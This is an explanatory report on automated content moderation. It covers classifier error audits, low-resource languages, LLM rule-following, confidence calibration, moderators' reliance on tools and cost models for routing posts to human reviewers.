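Hartmann and colleagues tested moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw. Between March and August 2024 they sent about five million queries, drawn from four sets of English texts that people had labelled as hateful or harmless. The table gives the error rates for two of these sets, one made up of long comments with mostly open abuse and the other of stereotypes and hints.

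| Service | Open abuse: harmless texts flagged | Open abuse: hateful texts missed | Hints and stereotypes: harmless texts flagged | Hints and stereotypes: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 58% | 2% | 50% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 26% | 9% | 53% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 28% | 32% | 42% |
| Perspective | 3% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

All five services missed more hate when writers only hinted at it. Google's missed the least, but only because it flagged so much. In another set, it flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half were harmless.

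The services relied heavily on group names. Hartmann and colleagues swapped these names in otherwise identical sentences and compared the scores, which run from 0 to 1. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with the name of the majority group. With that increase, a harmless sentence that scored 0.30 would score 0.54 and cross a threshold of 0.5.

Two of the researchers then read 928 wrongly flagged texts and 1,086 missed ones and recorded a likely reason for each error. Dialect, reclaimed words and replies to hate speech together made up 10% to 23% of the reasons for wrong flags, depending on the service, while plain or descriptive sentences that only mentioned a group made up 22% to 53%. Much of the over-removal therefore did not depend on subtle cultural meaning, since any careful reader could have seen that these sentences were harmless. The missed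 texts were harder to judge because many relied on implication or on an unfamiliar name for the target, and friendly words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered their scores.

Some of the errors came from the choice of threshold. Perspective classified only 62% of one implied-hate dataset correctly, although its scores separated hateful texts from harmless ones fairly well (an AUC of 0.83). A lower threshold would have caught more of the hate but raised more false alarms. The services may also have changed since 2024.

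### Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua

Shahid and colleagues interviewed 22 experts who build language tools or detect harmful content, most of whom specialise in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. The first three languages each have at least 80 million speakers, and Quechua has about 8 million. All four are still low-resource languages, which means that developers have little text and few labelled examples to train models on.

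When current text is scarce, developers use whatever they can find. Quechua researchers criticised companies for relying on old Bible translations and colonial-era texts, which contain few examples of how people insult each other online. Kenyan researchers said that Google Translate tended to use outdated forms of Sheng, a mixture of Swahili and English. The available text can also be skewed. An industry practitioner explained that Western media mostly use the phrase "Allahu Akbar" (God is great) in reports about terrorism, so models learn that association, although people say it to express everyday joy and sorrow.

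A company has to know what language a post is in before it can choose the right classifier or moderator. Many Tamil speakers write in Latin letters and mix in English. Language identification programs may mistake this writing for English, or for a similar mix of English and Kannada, which is related to Tamil. The error affects every later step, and the post may go to a moderator who can't read it.

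Even when the language is correctly identified, a method designed around English can break words in the wrong places. Language models cut text into short pieces called tokens, usually chosen by how often they occur. This works well for English, which has plenty of data and fairly simple word forms. The Quechua word *rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", consists of *rima* (speak), *nqa* (future) and *kuma* (emphasis). A tokeniser with little Quechua to learn from may cut across these parts and produce meaningless fragments. A Quechua linguist reported much better results with a tokeniser based on the language's grammar.

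A similar problem affects programs that reduce words to their roots. One such program turns a Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, into the word for "sprout", so the harassment goes undetected.

These interviews help explain how errors arise but can't show how often they occur. Many of the complaints concern older models such as mBERT. Current language models don't reduce words to roots, although most still choose tokens by frequency. Shahid and colleagues also argue that data scarcity results partly from business decisions, because platforms restrict researchers' access to posts and invest little in less profitable markets. One interviewee, a former Meta employee, said the company's safety team had put the United States first.

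### Models that read the rules

In policy-as-prompt moderation, a platform can now give a language model its rules in ordinary prose and ask whether a post breaks them, instead of training a classifier on thousands of labelled posts. Reddit has such a tool, which judges whether posts violate the "intent" of a community's rules. According to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026), more than 700 communities had tested it by August, and their moderators choose whether it flags suspected violations or removes them.

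The main advantage of moderating by prompting a language model is speed, since a community that wants to allow a reclaimed word can add a sentence to the prompt instead of retraining the model. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, accept this but argue that a written policy doesn't reliably control what a model does. The company that built the model has given it instructions that take priority over the platform's, so an instruction the community can't see may override a rule that permits a word. They also worry that volunteers who no longer apply their own rules will get less practice in interpreting them, and may start rewording them to suit the model.

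Their paper is an argument based on earlier research, but some experiments support the first point. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 language models different rules for different settings, such as a shopping site and a live esports chat. The models often kept the same judgements when the rules changed, especially when a rule allowed something they had learned to treat as unsafe. For example, a model might flag a question about a sexual health problem in a health forum that permits such questions. The result needs some caution because a panel of three language models supplied most of the "right" answers, and people decided only the cases on which all three disagreed.

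Community-specific rules are harder still. *PluRule* (2026) tested models on 13,371 rule violations from 1,989 Reddit communities in nine languages. GPT-5.2 did only slightly better than a trivial baseline, even with extended reasoning. Larger models and more context helped only marginally, and models did better on common rules, such as those on civility. The benchmark pairs each violation with a comment from the same discussion that is labeled acceptable, so a tool that always answered "no rule broken" would be right half the time (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026, *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*). Some of the "acceptable" comments may be violations that moderators missed, which would make the models look worse than they are.

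Past decisions can supply some of what written rules leave out. Mazzoni and Failla tested two systems that return a choice or a probability instead of written text. They gave each system the rules and the five most similar past cases with their outcomes. One system generally got better at identifying the broken rule. With the other, the cases often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at separating good posts from bad. A community's earlier rulings on a local joke may therefore help a tool judge the next one, if the tool can use them.

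Models have made clearer progress across languages. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested hate-speech detection in eight languages and varieties spoken in Southeast Asia. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model flags harmless posts or misses hateful ones. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, scored between 80 in Thai and 89 in Indonesian. A weaker model, Pangea, scored 74 in Vietnamese but only 54 in Tagalog. Further training had mixed results, raising one model's Tagalog score from 58 to 74 but lowering another's Mandarin score from 77 to 65.

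The models did worst on posts that quote hateful language to condemn it, whichever language the posts were in, and they also had difficulty with slang. Ng and colleagues deliberately used short, clear statements, most of which were in only one language, so the scores probably overstate how well the models would do on real posts that mix languages or depend on an earlier reply.

### Do models signal when they are unsure?

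A moderation tool that misses context would do less harm if it reported low confidence in those cases. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested whether models do this, using about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven existing benchmarks. It compared six general-purpose language models with four built for moderation.

The general-purpose models made very different kinds of error. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. One of the harmless items Llama flagged was a sentence about how hard and how freeing it had been to come out to one's parents.

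All six were overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which pulls every probability *p* toward 50% according to a single number, *T*:

adjusted *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z/T)), where z = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

The best values of *T* ranged from 2.7, which lowers a label's confidence from 99% to 85%, to 9, which lowers it to 62%. The correction cut the models' calibration errors to between about a sixth and a third of their original size. But it didn't change any labels or their order of confidence, so it couldn't help anyone work out which labels to doubt.

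To find out how well the order of confidence singled out errors, Hu measured how many remained if a person reviewed the half of the items on which a model was least confident. Converted to 1,000 posts, his results for three of the models are:

| Model | Errors before review | Errors among the 500 most confident labels | Share of errors sent to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 136 | 22 | 84% |
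| Gemma-2-9B | 173 | 42 | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 322 | 124 | 62% |

Choosing posts at random would send the reviewer 50% of the errors, so confidence is informative for all three models, though only modestly for OLMo. The models Hu tested this way are fairly small and no longer new.

All of Hu's items were in English, and he did not report results by dialect. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites earlier work that found models' confidence to be worse calibrated in low-resource languages and in languages very different from English. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions made them overconfident in low-resource languages, even when the training data contained none of those languages, without making them more accurate. A platform that relies on low confidence to catch its tool's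 mistakes may therefore miss the largest share of them in the languages where the tool makes the most mistakes.

### Why confident errors are the hardest to catch

A moderation tool can misclassify a local greeting with 95% confidence because the input lacks the local context that would change its answer. Its confidence will drop only if its training data showed that the same words can be friendly in one place and insulting in another.

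A tool can be well calibrated over the whole queue and still be overconfident on posts in a dialect it handles badly. Suppose it labels 1,000 posts with 95% confidence and gets 950 right, so its confidence matches its overall accuracy. If 50 of the posts are in that dialect, the tool could get 920 of the other 950 right but only 30 of the 50 dialect posts, which is 60% accuracy at a stated confidence of 95%.

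A moderator who speaks the dialect and judges 85% of such posts correctly will defer to the tool if she takes its score at face value. She will then get 30 of the 50 posts right instead of about 42.

A colleague who doesn't speak the dialect is even less likely to catch the error, because the label looks plausible to him and he has no other reading of the post. A second reviewer won't see the post either if the platform sends only low-confidence cases for review. The team will catch the error only if the post reaches someone who understands it and is willing to contradict a confident label. If one moderator in five speaks the dialect, and she overrules such labels half the time, the team will catch only one error in ten. She may also become less willing to overrule the tool as it builds a good record on other posts, as happened to participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment.

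### Human moderators miss context too

Replacing the tool with a person wouldn't necessarily help, and a strong multilingual model might well do better than a moderator who barely knows the dialect. One of Shahid and colleagues' interviewees said that their company had assigned Kenyan moderators to label posts in Swahili dialects they didn't understand. Another recalled that during the Arab Spring uprisings, which began in 2010, a social media company had only two Arabic-speaking moderators, who could hardly have known the politics and slang of every country involved.

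Even people who know the language may disagree. Interviewees said some words change meaning from region to region, so annotators label the same post differently depending on where they come from. Annotators' personal experience also affects their labels. A researcher working on Tamil said that the male gig workers whom companies usually recruit would rate the comment "you are my sweetheart" as harmless, while women who had received such comments recognised it as part of a wider pattern of harassment. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023), a study of Reddit, also lists moderators' biases among the difficulties of the work.

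How much people agree when labeling posts depends partly on the posts. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Native speakers who checked Ng and colleagues' deliberately clear examples reached 0.85. The two coders who sorted the commercial services' mistakes for Hartmann and colleagues reached only about 0.6, even after discussing how to apply the categories. They were also unsure about roughly one text in eight, and decided that some texts labeled harmless were hateful. So some of the errors that audits count against a tool are posts on which careful readers disagree.

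A classifier that misreads a greeting will probably misread it in every similar post, whereas several moderators are less likely to share a gap in knowledge. A moderator who doesn't recognise a phrase can also ask a colleague, if she has time to do so and still meet her target.

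## Do people withdraw reliance when a tool misses context?

Some people rely less on a tool after it misses context, mostly those who know the language or community well enough to notice the mistake. They may stop using the tool even for posts it handles well. People who don't notice the mistake keep following the tool. Most of the evidence from moderation comes from interviews, because researchers have rarely measured how reliance changes after a context failure.

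### Three responses to a context failure

Suppose a classifier labels a greeting in a moderator's home dialect as a threat. She might stop reading its labels altogether, or ignore them only on posts in that dialect. She might also accept the label and never learn that it was wrong.

In the earlier queue of English and Amharic posts, the calibrated response was to stop relying on the tool only for Amharic, where the moderator was more accurate than the tool. She made 930 correct decisions that way. She would have made 880 if she had noticed nothing and followed the tool on every post, and 850 if she had stopped using it altogether.

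In that queue, abandoning the tool did more harm than failing to notice its weakness, but this depends on the mix of posts. The tool is 10 percentage points more accurate than she is in English and 25 points less accurate in Amharic. If *s* is the share of posts in Amharic, abandoning the tool beats following it everywhere when

25 × s > 10 × (1 − s)

which is true once Amharic makes up more than about 29% of the queue.

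Selective withdrawal isn't always right either. If the tool is worse than the moderator on every kind of post, she should stop using it. If she can't read Amharic, her own guesses may be worse than the tool's 60%, and she would do better to pass the post to a colleague who can. She also has to judge which posts to doubt the tool on. Doubting it only on that one greeting is too narrow, and doubting it in every language but English is too broad if it does well in some of them.

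### What moderators told Bloomberg

In *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*, a 2025 Bloomberg report reprinted by The Star, 12 of 13 professional moderators said their AI tools made the work harder. These are self-reports, with no logs to check them against.

Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a moderation firm in Kazakhstan, said the tool's suggestions were off about 80% of the time. "We don't even look at them," she told Bloomberg. If her estimate is right, dropping the tool may well be calibrated. (The tool presumably chooses among more than two answers. If it chose only between "keep" and "remove" and was wrong 80% of the time, she could do the opposite of what it suggested and be right 80% of the time.)

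A moderator whom Bloomberg calls Kevin screens TikTok videos from sub-Saharan Africa. He said the AI tool he works with fails up to 70% of the time, but he corrects it video by video. For example, it has pointed to a car's fuel gauge instead of the speedometer, which read 200 kilometres per hour. Kevin has to deal with the tool's output whether he trusts it or not, so we can't tell much about his reliance from his continued use of it.

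Other moderators described specific ways their tools fail. One who handles Dutch videos said that AI misses regional context, such as the different dialects of Flemish. Another said it reliably detects skimpy underwear but makes no exception for people standing near water. Several said it can identify children in images but has trouble recognising grooming in text, where predators use innocuous phrases such as "Meet me on the ghost app". A moderator who knows these limits could rely on the tool to detect skimpy clothing and judge for herself whether the setting makes it acceptable. The interviews don't show how often moderators divide the work this way.

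Someone who has stopped looking at a tool's suggestions will also miss any improvement in them. A Nigerian moderator whom Bloomberg calls Peter used to report slurs the AI had missed. His company's system eventually began to catch some of them, including a derogatory Hausa word for marginalised groups.

The percentages are estimates from memory, and people tend to remember striking errors better than routine successes. Some of the moderators expected AI to replace them, which gave them a reason to stress its failings. TikTok told Bloomberg that its use of AI to support moderation was at a very early stage and that it sets quality benchmarks for new tools. Meta said that mistakes make up a small share of the content it removes, but the rate could still be high in Hausa or Flemish.

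### WhatsApp administrators who drafted rules with AI

WhatsApp encrypts its messages, so the company sees little of what people share in groups, and each group's administrators have to moderate it. For *Creating Group Rules with AI*, Nayak, Shahid and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of these administrators in India. Four ran formal university groups, five ran semi-formal ones, such as a neighbourhood association, and eleven ran groups of friends or family.

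Each session was a video call that lasted about an hour. The administrators first asked Meta AI, the chatbot built into WhatsApp, to draft rules for their group, and thought aloud as they revised the draft. They then looked at mock-ups of a chatbot that scanned a group's messages, listed problematic ones, proposed new rules and warned offenders.

Most appreciated the drafts, which included useful rules they hadn't thought of. The administrator of a support group for people with albinism, a condition that affects vision, liked a rule asking members to keep audio messages short and clear. Others edited the drafts. One changed a ban on business promotions to allow those from within the neighbourhood. Another removed a rule that family members should support each other "through thick and thin", because the family took this for granted.

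Administrators sometimes failed to notice what the tool had left out. One, who ran a group for buying beauty products, forgot to include the purchasing instructions from her existing rules. Another left out his ban on explicit content, although he had introduced it after an incident in the group. Both knew their groups well, so knowing the context doesn't guarantee that a person will notice when a tool misses it. To notice an omission, an administrator has to remember the missing rule, whereas an unsuitable rule is visible on the screen.

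The administrators had more doubts about letting AI enforce the rules. Many wanted it to distinguish sarcasm from hostility, and casual political jokes from propaganda, but questioned whether it could, especially in messages that weren't in English. The administrator of the beauty group feared that it would flag sarcastic jokes as spam and references to films or memes as offensive. Others had similar worries about messages that mix languages.

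The administrators therefore wanted to keep the final say. They were willing to let AI summarise violations and point out trends, but many wanted to deal with offenders themselves, or at least edit a warning before it went out. Some also wanted to discuss proposed rules with their fellow administrators or the whole group. Nayak and colleagues call this "boundary work", a sociological term for how people mark off certain tasks as their own.

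Personal safety mattered as well as accuracy. A woman who ran a large group of mostly male computer science students said she might let AI send warnings to members she didn't know, because they might harass her if she sent them herself. She could sensibly delegate this even if she thought the tool was worse than she was at judging jokes.

The administrators used Meta AI only in English and didn't share any real chats, so they were predicting context failures they hadn't seen. They withheld reliance in advance, which is different from withdrawing it after an error. Their caution may be justified, given how often models misinterpret slang and quotation. But an administrator who never tries the tool on a mixture of Hindi and English won't find out whether it works on such messages.

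### Why withdrawal depends on what the person knows

To withdraw reliance selectively, a person has to notice that the tool was wrong, identify the kind of case it got wrong, and recognise the next such case. These steps require some of the knowledge that the tool lacks.

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that shows how much difference this knowledge makes. In it, 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C., helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find a lost item. They read four of her messages in Spanish with an English machine translation. For each message, they rated the translation, chose which of two pictures matched the message, and then learned whether their choice was right.

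The second and third translations contained errors. Some visitors saw clumsy wording, such as "bristle instrument" for a stringed instrument. Others saw a change in meaning that didn't affect the choice of picture. Others saw a change that pointed to the wrong picture, as when a message about stepping on letters in many languages became "Write letters", which suggested a wall of sticky notes instead of a decorated floor.

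| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Noticed clumsy wording | Noticed changed meaning | Chose worse when the translation was misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No measurable difference |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |

Participants who knew a little Spanish could notice bad wording but not a misleading translation. Few participants had good Spanish, so the experiment could have missed a modest drop in their accuracy.

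Visitors who had chosen the wrong picture because of a translation error were more likely to say that they compared the Spanish and English texts. Comparing the texts didn't help those without good Spanish. They had learned that the tool could fail, but they couldn't tell which translations to doubt. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who don't know the language often rely on a translation because they can't check it, not because they are confident that it is right.

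Visitors also rated their willingness to use the translator again on a five-point scale. The average was 2.90 after misleading translations, 2.81 after clumsy but harmless ones, and 3.00 after harmless changes of meaning. Awkward wording therefore put people off about as much as errors that led them to the wrong picture. These differences are small, and the experiment didn't test whether visitors went on to rely on the translator less.

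### Moderators from another culture

*LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether background information can make up for a moderator's lack of local knowledge. Two graduate students, one from Indonesia and one from Germany, first judged 16 Korean comments in English translation, choosing "offensive", "non-offensive" or "I don't know" for each.

Each student got nine right, or 56%. Of their other 14 answers, eight were "I don't know" and six were wrong. Both said "I don't know" about a comment that mentioned the Northwest Youth League, because they had never heard of it. They had the same problem with a meme about *Gag Concert*, a Korean comedy show that people mention when real events seem absurd.

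But the students marked a call to "root out pro-Japanese collaborators" as offensive. Koreans widely condemn those who collaborated with Japanese colonial rule, and the Korean annotators considered the comment acceptable. An unfamiliar name made the students aware that they lacked information, whereas "root out" seemed clear enough to judge. A moderator who misreads a comment that seems clear has no reason to question a tool that makes the same mistake.

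Park and colleagues then built a system to supply the missing background. GPT-4o picks out phrases that may need explaining, searches the web and writes a factual note, without saying whether the comment is offensive. Three copies of GPT-4o read the comment with its note and vote. If they all agree, their decision stands. Otherwise, three people from outside Korea read both, and the majority decides.

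In a small test with 12 comments, the notes raised the average accuracy of three non-Korean participants from 22% to 61%, and GPT-4o's from 67% to 92%. The participants judged the same comments twice, so some of their improvement may have come from the repetition.

The main test used 171 comments.

| | Comments | GPT-4o baseline | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by the AI's unanimous vote | 143 | 72% | 78% |
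| Decided by people | 28 | 67% | 75% |
| All | 171 | 71% | 78% |

People had to read only 28 comments, 83.6% fewer than the full set. The system got about 11 more comments right than the baseline, but about nine of those were comments that no person read. The notes probably account for much of the gain. People got 21 of the disputed comments right, compared with 17 for the best of the three AI voters.

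The AI was unanimous but wrong on 31 comments, which is 82% of the system's 38 errors. None of these comments reached a person, so nobody could overrule the AI. The original Korean annotators had disagreed on 17 of the 31 and had all agreed on the other 14. The system did slightly worse than the baseline on comments that required factual knowledge of Korea (75% against 78%), but better on those that depended on Korean attitudes or internet culture.

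These results show that notes can help people judge unfamiliar posts, but they don't show that notes help people rely less on a faulty tool. The human voters saw the AI's note but made their own decision, and Park and colleagues didn't test what happened when a note was wrong. Someone who needs a note to understand a Korean meme will find it hard to tell when the note is wrong.

### Does distrust spread to the whole tool?

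A moderator who notices a failure still has to decide how much of the tool to distrust. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, 2022) describes two strategies, using the example of a car with several automated functions. If the adaptive cruise control fails, a driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while a driver with system-wide trust also loses trust in the other functions.

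Experiments with machines have found system-wide trust, in which people judge a group of devices as a whole. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight, each with an automated aid of different reliability. Participants seemed to form one overall impression of reliability instead of judging each aid separately. They were also doing a tracking task, which may have left them little attention for telling the aids apart. Winter, Rice and colleagues, in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Make Predictions About Trust in Transportation Automation*, cite three studies in which one unreliable device lowered people's trust in others.

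The experiment closest to the case of a tool with uneven language skills is *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025). In it, 32 hired bilingual writers each wrote one English and one Spanish advertisement for a wildlife charity with help from an AI assistant. The assistant used Llama 3.1 8B, which scores higher in English than in Spanish on instruction-following tests. Half the writers started in English and half in Spanish.

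Writers who had used the Spanish assistant first relied less on the English one afterwards. Tiredness could also have reduced use in the second task, but there was some evidence that writers who began in English used the Spanish assistant more, which tiredness wouldn't explain. With only 16 writers in each order, the result needs replication. The result also concerns how much help people took with their writing, not whether they followed advice that contradicted their own judgement.

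Biswas and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Erlei and others, in which people delegated predictions on two unrelated tasks to an AI system. When the system made a systematic error on one task, people delegated less on the other too. In an experiment by Pareek and others, people used the AI's performance on familiar material to decide how much to trust it on unfamiliar material. A good record on posts in standard English could therefore lead a moderator to trust the tool on dialect posts she can't judge.

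Some spreading is reasonable, because one fault can affect several functions. Suppose a moderator thinks there is an 80% chance that her tool is right on 95% of English posts and 60% of Amharic ones, and a 20% chance that it is right on only 60% in both languages. A wrong Amharic label is equally likely either way, so it shouldn't change her view of the tool's English. A wrong English label is eight times as likely if the tool is weak in both languages, and it raises the chance of this from 20% to 67%:

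(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67

If she hadn't suspected that the tool was weak in Amharic, a wrong Amharic label could reasonably make her a little warier of it in general. But she would be making a mistake if she stopped using it for English despite good evidence that it works well in that language.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The accounts of how moderators treat a tool that misses context come from interviews with 33 people, 13 by Bloomberg and 20 by Nayak and colleagues. The experiments with translators, writing assistants and gauges measured related outcomes, such as accuracy, willingness to use a tool again, or trust across devices. None measured whether moderators stopped following a tool after it misread a post in a particular dialect.

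A direct test would use working moderators who share a language, half of whom also speak one of its dialects. They would judge each post, some standard and some in dialect, before and after seeing the tool's label. Partway through, the tool would start mislabeling dialect posts for one randomly chosen group. A second group would see the same number of errors, but on standard posts, and a third would see no increase in errors. Half of each group would learn the right answers, since people without feedback may never notice the errors.

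The main measure would be the change in the reliance level, which is how often people adopt the tool's answer when it differs from their own:

withdrawal = reliance level before the failures − reliance level after them

spread = withdrawal on standard posts ÷ withdrawal on dialect posts

Suppose reliance falls from 0.70 to 0.30 on dialect posts and from 0.75 to 0.65 on standard ones, after subtracting any change in the group with no extra errors. The spread is the drop on standard posts divided by the drop on dialect posts, or 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25, so people mostly limited their distrust to dialect posts. A spread near 1 would mean that they had come to distrust the whole tool. If reliance on dialect posts barely falls, the ratio means little, and most likely people didn't notice the failures or didn't act on them.

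The tool would still have to label some dialect posts correctly after the failures began. Otherwise, moderators who rejected all of its labels on dialect posts would look as discerning as those who could pick out the wrong ones. A panel that includes dialect speakers would have to decide the correct labels.

The experiment would also have to be larger than most of those so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between reliance levels of 0.75 and 0.65, researchers need about 325 disagreements on standard posts in each group. If moderators disagree with the tool on one post in five, each group needs more than 1,600 posts. The number rises further because decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other, but a platform collects that many decisions quickly.

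## Which cases should the AI decide, and which should go to a person?

An AI tool should decide a case alone when the expected harm from its mistakes is less than the expected harm from a person's mistakes plus the value of that person's time. Platforms can approximate this by sending a post to a moderator whenever the tool's confidence is below a set threshold. But this misses posts that the tool misjudges with high confidence, so platforms also need to send moderators a random sample of posts, as well as posts selected by features such as language.

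### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a mistake about a post costs the platform *C* and a review costs *R*. The tool has a probability *p* of being wrong about this post, and the reviewer has a probability *q*. If the tool decides, the expected cost is *p* × *C*. If a person decides, it is *R* + *q* × *C*. The platform should therefore escalate the post when

*p* × *C* > *R* + *q* × *C*

or, put another way, when *p* − *q* > *R* ÷ *C*.

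Suppose the tool labels a post "keep" with 80% confidence, and its confidence is well calibrated, so the probability that the label is wrong, *p*, is 0.20. A review takes 90 seconds and costs $0.50 at $20 an hour. The platform puts the cost of a mistake at $5, and the reviewer is wrong on 8% of similar posts.

Tool decides: 0.20 × $5 = $1.00

Person decides: $0.50 + 0.08 × $5 = $0.90

The post should go to the reviewer, but only by a small margin. With these costs, the tool should decide only when it is at least 82% confident. If the only reviewer on shift were wrong on 15% of such posts, a review would cost $1.25 in total, and the tool should decide instead.

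The reviewer's error rate has to be measured on posts like the ones she will receive. A moderator who is right on 92% of all posts may do much worse on the ones that are difficult for the tool. If so, a platform that uses her overall rate will escalate too many posts.

Most platforms would also consider missing a threat worse than wrongly removing a joke. Suppose a missed violation costs $20, a wrongful removal costs $5, and the reviewer is the same as before. The cheapest choice then depends on how likely the post is to break the rules.

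| Chance that the post breaks the rules | Tool keeps it | Tool removes it | Person decides | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $0.60 | $4.85 | $0.94 | Keep |
| 10% | $2.00 | $4.50 | $1.02 | Person |
| 50% | $10.00 | $2.50 | $1.50 | Person |
| 70% | $14.00 | $1.50 | $1.74 | Remove |

The tool should keep posts it rates below about 5% likely to be harmful, remove those it rates above about 66%, and send the rest to a person. A post rated 90% likely to be harmless therefore goes to a person, while one rated 70% likely to be harmful is removed without review. No single confidence threshold would handle both posts this way.

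These calculations all assume that the tool's probabilities are accurate. If a tool is wrong on 20% of the posts it labels with 95% confidence, the platform will let the tool decide those posts when it should escalate them to a person. Hu found this kind of overconfidence in all six general-purpose models he tested.

### Learning to defer

A rule that sends cases to a person whenever the tool's confidence is below a threshold doesn't consider how well that person would judge them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer, which trains the routing rule on the person's strengths and weaknesses as well as the tool's. Its example is a skin cancer detection program that is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment and has low confidence in those cases. A confidence threshold would send them to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them,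 the program should decide.

Rejection learning, the older approach, gives the program a fixed penalty each time it declines to answer. In learning to defer, the penalty depends on how bad the person's decision is. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the person is equally good at every case, which is rarely true of moderators.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train such a system as a single model. If reviews are free and all mistakes are equally bad, the ideal rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. This is the cost rule with *R* set to zero. To learn it, the model treats "defer" as one more label alongside "keep" and "remove". Each training post comes with the correct answer and the person's answer, and the model tries to minimise

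loss = −log(probability of the correct label) − *h* × log(probability of "defer")

where *h* is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. The second term rewards the model for deferring on the kinds of post that the person gets right.

Training the two parts together can also produce a better classifier, because the model doesn't have to be accurate on cases the person handles well. In one test, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who recognised five of ten kinds of image perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, the jointly trained system was right 70% of the time, compared with 62% for a system that estimated the confidence of the model and the expert separately and picked the more confident.

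The advantage of joint training nearly disappeared on moderation data. Mozannar and Sontag used 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither, again with simulated experts. When the expert was weaker on tweets in African-American English, joint training reached 92.9% accuracy and comparing confidences reached 92.4%.

The same experiment showed that assigning cases by confidence can make decisions less fair. The classifier alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, by 22.6 percentage points. One simulated expert was equally accurate on both groups and had a gap of only 3 points. When the system chose between this expert and the classifier by confidence, the gap grew to 44.9 points. Mozannar and Sontag don't explain why, and their own method did not significantly reduce the gap. The expert may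 have corrected many of the classifier's low-confidence mistakes on other tweets, while its high-confidence mistakes on African-American English were never passed to the expert.

Research on learning to defer has usually assumed that human skill is fixed. Madras and colleagues describe the decision-maker as a "fixed, unknown black-box", and *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) still defines an expert as "a fixed predictor". But content moderators get tired, learn new slang and change jobs. Suppose a platform trains its deferral rule on the decisions of a moderator who is right on 85% of Amharic posts, where the AI tool is right on 60%. If she leaves and her replacement is right on 55%, the rule will keep sending him Amharic posts, although the tool is more accurate on them than he is.

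Madras and colleagues suggest training the rule on decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. That would make the rule less dependent on any one moderator, but it would also keep the rule from distinguishing a moderator who speaks Amharic from one who doesn't. Recent research, including *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), has begun to drop the assumption. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites further work on conditions that change over time and on sharing out the workload. Until such methods are shown to work in moderation, a platform that uses learning to defer will have to retrain its rule whenever its staff or its posts change much.

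### Rules that say when the model may act

People can also decide in advance where to trust a model. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked participants to write rules of the form "if a comment contains this word and the model classifies it as toxic, report it". Reddit's volunteer moderators already wrote simpler rules for AutoModerator, a program that reports every comment containing a chosen word, regardless of meaning. Under conditional delegation, the system reports only the comments that the model also classifies as toxic.

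The experiment involved 240 online workers and a model trained on comments from Wikipedia. Half the participants wrote rules for other Wikipedia comments and half for comments from Reddit, which were unlike the model's training data. They could search for a word, read the comments that contained it and see how the model had labelled them. Some also saw which words had influenced the model. A comparison group wrote AutoModerator-style rules without help from the model. Everyone had to submit at least ten rules and earned a bonus that rose with each toxic comment reported and fell with each harmless one.

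Lai and colleagues mainly measured precision, the share of reported comments that really were toxic. On both Wikipedia and Reddit, the participants' rules gave higher precision than the model acting alone. On Wikipedia they also beat the AutoModerator-style rules, so people and model together did better than either alone. The participants' rules did not have this second advantage on Reddit, where a few slurs were such strong signs of abuse that reporting every comment containing them worked at least as well as consulting the model.

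The Reddit data also show that a strict threshold can achieve little when a model is poorly suited to the data. Even when the model reported only comments it scored as at least 93% likely to be toxic, its precision was 58%, or about two false alarms for every three correct reports. Lai and colleagues had earlier tried a version of the model in a real Reddit community, but the moderators asked them to shut it down because of false alarms.

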